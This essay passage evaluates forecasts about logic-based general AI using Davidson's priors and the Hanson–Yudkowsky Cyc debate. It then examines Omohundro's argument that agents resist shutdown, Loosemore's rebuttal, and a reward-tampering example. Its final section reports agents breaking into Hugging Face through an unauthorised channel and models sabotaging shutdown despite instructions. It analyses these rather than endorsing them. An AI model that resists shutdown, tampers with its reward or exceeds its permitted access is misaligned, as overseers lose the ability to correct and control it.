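A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called the approach "useless" and objected that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. Nobody did run one experiment a year and check whether it had produced AGI. Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic, but argues that the results depend much more on the inputs than on the model. He tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple version. It gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about fifty years they were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

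The choice of trial affects the estimate, though. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as a trial, 8% for each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% for each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system.

Measuring trials by work done instead of years has two opposite effects on a forecast for logic-based AI. If each 1% increase in a field's accumulated work counts as one trial, a year of 7% growth contains about seven trials and a year of 1% growth contains one. The quiet decades after the expert-system market collapsed are therefore weaker evidence against the approach. But if the field stays quiet, future decades will also contain few trials. A defender who says that hardly anyone has worked on logic-based general AI since 1990 has good reason to think it may still be feasible,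 but not to expect it soon, unless researchers are returning to the field.

The starting date is also debatable. The usual choice is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Davidson also considers 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, though this date is more relevant to logic than to AI in general. One could also start in 1984 with Cyc.

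| Start of counting | Failures by 2026 | Chance next year, if *p* = 1/50 | Chance next year, if *p* = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 376 | 1/426 | 1/676 |
| 1956 | 70 | 1/120 | 1/370 |
| 1984 | 42 | 1/92 | 1/342 |

The figures for 1650 are too pessimistic because they count each year as a full attempt to build an intelligent computer, even before computers existed. Davidson therefore gives less weight to years with little technological progress, little economic growth or a small population. On those measures, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as between 139 and 220 trials.

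A more serious limitation is that the method, by design, takes no account of progress so far. It gives the same forecast to an approach that improves every year and one that has been stuck since 1975, if both started at the same time. Davidson meant his numbers as a starting point that people would adjust using what they know about the technology.

### Neural networks in 2011

We can test this reasoning on neural networks, because we know what happened. By the end of 2011, nobody had built a general-purpose neural system in the 53 years since Rosenblatt described the perceptron. The formula gives a chance of success in the next year of 1/103 if *p* is 1/50, and 1/353 if *p* is 1/300. For success by the end of 2023, it gives about 11% and 3%. By then, language models had clearly passed the four tests at least in part.

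One year before a neural network won the photograph-labelling contest, a forecaster could have made the same calculation for neural networks as for logic. If she had put the chance of no success by then at 20%, assuming neural networks were feasible, she would have lowered her estimate that they were feasible from 50% to 17%.

One surprise doesn't refute a forecast of 11%, since events with that probability should happen about one time in nine. Her clearest mistake would have been to treat a low probability as a final answer and stop paying attention. She would also have missed partial successes, such as the networks that read cheques, because under the formula anything short of a general system counts as failure.

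Calendar years were a poor measure of effort here too. According to Davidson, spending on computing for the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If each 1% increase in spending counts as a trial, a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. Counting this way would have given a higher forecast, but only to someone who foresaw the growth in spending, which would have been a bold prediction in 2011.

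Half a century of failure doesn't rule out success in the next decade, as neural networks showed, so supporters of logic have some reason for hope. But the two approaches faced different obstacles. Neural networks needed faster processors and more data, and both were becoming cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI. Cyc needed people to write its assertions by hand, and cheaper processors didn't reduce that work.

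### Powered flight and the problem of chosen examples

People who expect a long-delayed technology to arrive often cite powered flight. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, the arrangement that later succeeded. By the end of 1902, 103 years later, nobody had made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane. With *p* at 1/50, the formula gives a 1/153 chance of success in 1903 and even odds of success within 152 years.

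On 7 October 1903, Samuel Langley's government-funded flying machine fell into the Potomac. Two days later, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December. The formula would have predicted a much shorter wait than the newspaper did, but still one that was far too long. Someone who had followed how engines were getting lighter and how the Wrights' gliders performed could have made a better estimate than either.

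People had tried to fly by flapping wings like a bird's since long before Cayley, and nobody has turned that method into a practical passenger aircraft. The Wrights showed that the sceptics were wrong about flight, but not that flapping wings would work. In the same way, the success of language models is good evidence that machines can be general, but not that logic-based methods can make them so.

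The larger problem is that people remember flight because it succeeded. Davidson acknowledges that his list of ambitious technologies has the same bias. It contains 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. A new project's chance of success within 75 years could still be much lower than 50%. If there were also 99 comparable projects that never succeeded, only about 5% of the 110 would have finished in that time.

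A fair test of Davidson's method needs a list of technologies made before the results were known. He suggests using the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, which would presumably include some failures, but he left this for later work. He says the method would need different inputs for a project like alchemy. A forecaster should start counting much earlier, might give more weight to its being impossible, and would find very few people working on it today. Logic-based AI is somewhere between flight in 1902 and alchemy, and the number of years without success can't show which it resembles more.

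### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI might improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, including Hanson's "I Heart Cyc".

Hanson agreed with Lenat that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He thought researchers overrated architecture, the basic design of a system, and wasted effort by starting every project from nothing. Cyc had collected far more integrated knowledge than any other project, so he expected serious AI projects to import it, even if they changed the format. He didn't expect human-level AI soon, though, because Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense.

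This fitted Hanson's general view of technology. In the debate, he argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, not just a few big ones. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team understood very early what computers could do for people's work, but its tools didn't make its members radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding a few years later.

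Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well after the change. Cyc, he thought, might still be able to count, but would know nothing about the real world, because the apparent meaning of its statements came from the English words. He added that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good first step towards more.

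The test with random names is weaker than it looks. Cyc's inference engine would derive the same conclusions from renamed statements, just as planners solve renamed problems. Renaming stops a person from guessing what the statements are about. One reader of the blog pointed out that even then the meaning might be recoverable. A single statement that one unknown thing is on another could describe a cat on a mat or a cup on a table. Thousands of connected statements about the cat's eyes, food and relatives would leave far fewer possibilities. But finding the correct one could take an enormous amount of computing, and Cyc had no means of doing it.

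Yudkowsky was still right about Cyc's prospects. Hanson had argued that an AI able to use Cyc's tidy statements should come well before one able to learn from ordinary human writing. Another reader asked whether a future AI might learn directly from Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web instead of curated databases. Language models did roughly that, and the leading ones did not need Cyc. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or in the wrong format.

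People who have revisited the debate mostly agree with Yudkowsky about Cyc. Some of them think Hanson was right on a more fundamental point, that content matters more than architecture. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and many of them use similar basic designs. On this view, an AI would need a vast stock of human knowledge, as Hanson thought, but would not acquire it the way he expected.

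Others think this reading is too kind to Hanson, who also expected progress to require many separately built skills. That is hard to reconcile with one simple network learning hundreds of tasks from text. Yudkowsky's supporters can also point to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow programs to progress quickly without much content. Go also provides unlimited practice data, so language models seem a better guide to general systems, and their success supports Hanson's view on content.

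Yudkowsky made a large mistake of his own in expecting algorithms to matter much more than computing power. He guessed that a program about as intelligent as a person could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson, who attributed much of AI's progress to falling hardware costs, came closer to predicting the next decade.

Counting years would have settled their argument wrongly. In 2008 Cyc had gone 24 years without becoming general, and neural networks had gone 50. With *p* at 1/50 for both, the formula ranks Cyc higher, giving it a 1/74 chance of succeeding in the next year and neural networks 1/100. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc by asking what its symbols could do, but he went wrong on computing power through the same kind of reasoning about how minds work. A forecaster needs both the count and a theory of why the attempts failed, and shouldn't be very confident in either.

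### How language models change the forecast

If missing content was the main obstacle, the past seventy years may be a poor guide to the next twenty, because language models can now write logical statements in large numbers. In Davidson's framework, a forecaster could restart the count of failed years in 2023, which leaves only three. A first-year chance of 1/50 would then have fallen only to 1/53. Restarting the count is generous to the symbolic approach, since the small trials with Soar and OntoAgent haven't shown that language models can write reliable knowledge on the scale that Cyc needed.

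Language models also give researchers less reason to try, since they are the kind of rival success that McCarthy said might discourage him from pursuing logic. Researchers will probably keep building logical components for language models to use, because proofs and audits are valuable, but fewer may try to build general AI from logic alone. A feasible logic-based system could remain unbuilt for a long time if language models already do most of what people wanted from it.

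The most informative result would be for a language model to write a knowledge base that could handle a wide range of new tasks after the model was switched off. Even a partial success should raise the forecast considerably. If several well-funded attempts failed, that would be stronger evidence against feasibility than the older failures, because a shortage of hand-written knowledge could no longer be the explanation.

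## What the missing prototypes say about how such systems would behave

The long run of failures makes it less likely that anyone will build a logic-based general system, but it provides no evidence about whether such a system would let people switch it off. Some researchers still made confident forecasts about that, including Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher in Palo Alto, whose forecast provoked Loosemore.

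### The chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His main example was a robot that plays chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, gives the argument roughly as follows:

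1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Improving its own software helps with everything it does later, so a capable system will improve itself.
2. A careless change could alter the goal, so the system will first make its goal explicit.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. A system that removes all such inconsistencies acts as if it maximises expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
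4. The robot will protect its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess.
5. It will try to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, whether or not this hurts anyone.

Omohundro later wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the point about the off switch.

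As an invented example, suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, and disabling the switch would take as long as five games. The robot would lose 100 games on average by leaving the switch alone, so it disables the switch. If each game is worth one point and the designers subtract 200 points for touching the switch, the robot leaves it alone. Omohundro doubted that restrictions of this kind would hold. For example, he thought a system banned from modifying itself might build another machine to do the forbidden work.

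Today's superhuman chess programs do nothing to prevent people from switching them off, so great skill at a task isn't enough to produce the drives Omohundro describes. This doesn't refute his argument, which requires a system that can predict the effects of its actions on the wider world, because chess programs evaluate only moves on the board.

### Zero logical minds and seven billion human ones

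In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) quoted Omohundro's warning that such a machine will resist being turned off and break into other machines. Omohundro wrote that sentence about the chess robot, but Loosemore replaced the robot with "[the AGI]".

Loosemore argued that warnings like this one assume a particular kind of machine, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It is a logic-based system in which each symbol stands for something in the world and statements can be true to a degree. The symbols can't contain hidden machinery that would make their combinations unpredictable. The machine's goals are written as statements of the same kind. It breaks each goal into subgoals and chooses whatever leads to the highest expected utility. Loosemore traced this part of the design to the means-ends analysis of GPS.

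He then counted the systems of this type that worked at or near the human level and found "precisely zero". There were many narrow logic-based programs but no general one. He wrote that zero "is not a good number to quote" in support of claims about how such systems would inevitably behave.

Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Reading bad handwriting is somewhat similar. People read the same ambiguous mark as an H between T and E but as an A between C and T, because the neighbouring letters favour those readings. The system's motivation would also come from many weak constraints, so one badly written goal would have less influence. Loosemore counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of such systems.

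His count of logical systems is still right, but there are even fewer relevant examples than it suggests. Cyc had broad knowledge in logical form but answered questions instead of pursuing a goal of its own. The AIXI approximation pursued reward but contained no logical statements. Nobody has built even a weak general system that combines broad logical knowledge with the pursuit of a goal.

Even without general prototypes, planners provide some evidence, because they already do a simple version of the reasoning that worried Omohundro. Suppose a PDDL file describes a robot whose only route to the goal passes a sensor that cuts the robot's power. If the file also includes an action for disabling the sensor, any valid plan will disable it before the robot passes. The planner doesn't have to be programmed to value survival, but someone does have to write the sensor and the action into the file,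 whereas a general system would have to discover such things for itself.

### Knowing what people meant

Loosemore also argued that the scenarios contradict themselves. In one, which Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker* in 2012, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. A machine clever enough to do this would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and its searches stop early. When its programmers object to the drip, it has strong evidence of a mistake. Loosemore thought it could carry on only if its designers had built in what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, so that it never questioned its own conclusions. He predicted that a real system would notice the contradiction and redesign itself around swarm relaxation.

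Loosemore later posted a version of the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, where a commenter called Furcas replied that the machine needn't think itself infallible. It could understand that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake and still not act on this, because they had programmed it to make people happy, not to do what they wanted. Loosemore answered that Omohundro had agreed in person that these designs assumed the doctrine. Loosemore is the only source for that conversation, and the argument doesn't seem to need the doctrine.

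Furcas has the better argument, because wrong beliefs and wrong goals have different effects. If a building robot overestimates the strength of a beam, its bridge collapses and it fails by its own standard, so it has a reason to correct the belief. If its goal counts only the number of bridges, it can succeed by building hundreds where nobody needs them. It can learn from complaints what people think, but that doesn't give it a reason to stop. A machine could therefore be very good at correcting its beliefs without ever correcting its goal, which also answers Loosemore's claim that a machine capable of ignoring such an obvious error would have made similar errors throughout its development and never become intelligent.

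Loosemore argues more convincingly that designers don't have to build a machine this way. They could add code that checks each plan with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky had called checking a good idea but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that without first asking their permission. The answer depends on how the designers write the check. If the machine's goal is to maximise approval, rewiring brains would serve that goal, but a rule against acting without prior approval forbids it. The rule is safer, but designers still have to define approval to exclude any obtained by deception.

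Another difficulty used to be that programmers had to write the goal before the machine understood anything, so they couldn't just tell it to do what they meant. Language models have partly reversed that order, because they learn a great deal about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions. This makes a goal easier to state, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that pursues it.

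### What the warnings assume

Loosemore was wrong to think that the warnings depend on logic. Omohundro said in his talk that he didn't care whether people built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Another scenario that Loosemore attacked, in which an AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, starts from a neural network trained to recognise smiling people.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more recent model that also doesn't use logic. A designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1, but they are too complex to write down. The agent therefore optimises an approximation, which it might learn from people's choices between pairs of recorded histories. One assumption is that the score depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. A penalty for touching the off switch, whatever happens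 afterwards, would violate that assumption.

Omohundro's argument requires a system that consistently pursues a fixed goal. Loosemore could reply that a swarm relaxation system wouldn't do this. People are some evidence for him, since they want many things at once and often change their minds. Omohundro expected self-improvement to remove such inconsistencies over time. They disagree about whether general systems tend to become single-minded, and the number of logic-based prototypes has little bearing on that.

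People are poor evidence that swarm relaxation is safe. All seven billion have roughly the same kind of brain, so for questions about design the sample size is closer to one. Some people murder or start wars. Much of what restrains the rest may come from evolved social feelings and from nobody being strong enough to overpower everyone else. A machine could process information in a similar way without either restraint.

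Loosemore also made predictions about machines that didn't exist. In a longer version of his paper, published by the think tank IEET, he concedes that swarm relaxation systems with general intelligence "have not been built yet" but predicts that they will be "inherently stable". His forecast that even the worst-designed logical system would never become dangerous is as categorical as anything Omohundro wrote. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts nearly the opposite, that a system will usually resist changes to its goal. It allows a few exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals. If the lack of working examples is a reason to doubt Omohundro, it is equally a reason to doubt that a logical system would correct itself.

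### When theory can predict an unbuilt machine

Engineers sometimes predict the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for rockets. To gain speed *v* with exhaust leaving at speed *u*, a rocket must start with *e*^(*v*/*u*) times its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance, so a single-stage rocket with exhaust at 3 km/s must start with *e*³ times its final mass, or about 20 times. No rocket put anything into orbit until 1957, but people could rely on the equation before then because it follows from the conservation of momentum, which physicists had tested on many other objects. They couldn't use it to predict whether a particular engine would explode.

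A forecast like this needs a well-supported theory and a machine that meets the theory's assumptions. Bylander's result about planning meets both conditions, so we can be nearly certain that no future planner will solve every STRIPS problem quickly. The mathematics in Omohundro's argument is also sound, but it is much less clear that a real general system would meet the argument's assumptions.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. They find that it can never tell whether a reward stands for something good in the world or is itself the goal, because no observation can rule out the second possibility. This gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward.

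Suppose a person inspects a kitchen every evening and types in a reward for the cleaning robot. Given everything the robot has seen, the reward could depend on either how clean the kitchen is or what number is typed in. Say the robot considers the first explanation 80% likely and the second 20%. Cleaning earns 0.8 a day on average. If the robot neglects the kitchen and types in a 1 itself, it earns 1 under the second explanation and 0 under the first.

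With 100 days left, cleaning every day earns 80. Tampering on the first day reveals which explanation is right, and the robot can then choose the better option. It earns 100 if tampering works and 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 if it doesn't, for an average of about 83.4 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 79.2), so it tampers. With only one day left, tampering earns 0.2 on average and cleaning earns 0.8, so it cleans. Making agents short-sighted in this way is one of several remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss, though they have concerns about all of them.

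In an article for The Decoder, they argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with human survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a similar conclusion, that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, but calls it "subject to two assumptions". Even the kitchen example works only if the robot thinks of the second explanation, plans far enough ahead, can reach the keyboard, and would lose little from a failed attempt. If the owner would scrap the robot after one attempt, for instance, it might be better off cleaning.

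How the system gets its goal also matters. If programmers write a logic-based system's goal as a statement about the kitchen, the system doesn't have to infer the goal from rewards, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. Omohundro made a similar distinction. A chess robot has a reason to change its win counter if its goal is to maximise the counter, but not if its goal is to win actual games. Programmers could still describe the kitchen badly, and the system would then pursue the wrong goal for a different reason.

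*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI, an ideal agent, stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. A kitchen robot's processor is part of its environment, where someone can unplug it or spill water on it. AIXI's formula doesn't represent the agent's own hardware as part of the world, so it is a poor guide to how a real machine would treat its off switch.

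Analogies are even weaker, because they don't include the conditions under which they hold. Omohundro compared his robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and Loosemore compared future machines to ordinary people. Either comparison might be apt, but a forecaster would need a theory to know which similarities matter.

### What working neural systems have done

People can now check some of the old forecasts against working general-purpose systems, although these systems are neural. The most serious incident was in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of the agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had communicated through an unauthorised channel. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

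The cause of a single incident is difficult to isolate, so controlled experiments are useful. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave language models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to continue the task, even when instructed not to interfere with it. Sabotage rates reached 97% but varied greatly with the wording and position of the instructions.

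| Forecast | Evidence from neural systems |
|---|---|
| A system will interfere with attempts to shut it down | Some models do, under some conditions |
| It will break into other machines | OpenAI's agents did |
| It will protect a fixed goal | Not shown by these cases |
| It will misread a simple instruction such as "make people happy" | Mostly wrong, since language models can explain why a forced dopamine drip is not what people mean |
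| Systems not based on logic will be inherently stable | Wrong, if language models count as such systems |

Omohundro did well on the first two forecasts, since nobody wrote a rule telling these models to sabotage a shutdown or attack a company. But the experiment doesn't show that his explanation is right. Developers train models to finish tasks, and this could teach them a general habit of getting past obstacles without giving them a stable goal. That would also help explain why a change of wording made so much difference, since a system that consistently pursued one goal should be less sensitive to wording.

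Current models usually understand ordinary instructions, so Loosemore and others who found crude misunderstanding implausible in an intelligent machine were mostly right. The shutdown experiment also supports Furcas's distinction between understanding and caring, because some models broke clear instructions. Language models resemble Loosemore's alternative, a swarm relaxation system, much more than his logical machine, because their knowledge is spread over billions of weights and no line of code states their goal. He could still object that they aren't true swarm relaxation systems, since developers train them to earn high scores.

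The lack of prototypes leaves open how a logic-based system would act. Language models get their tendencies from training, which can reward behaviour that developers never intended. The builders of a logic-based system would write its goals and rules and could read them before running it. They could look for a rule that allowed it to disable a switch. If it disabled one anyway, a record of its inferences, like Cyc's, could show why. But even readable rules can have consequences that nobody foresees, especially in a system with millions of rules.

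The existing logic-based programs suggest a different danger. MYCIN's cholera advice, which ignored the fatal loss of fluids, is much closer to the old stories of literal-minded machines than anything in the experiments with language models. A general logical system might not be as literal-minded, because it would need to have overcome much of that brittleness to handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, but nobody knows how its builders would have done it.
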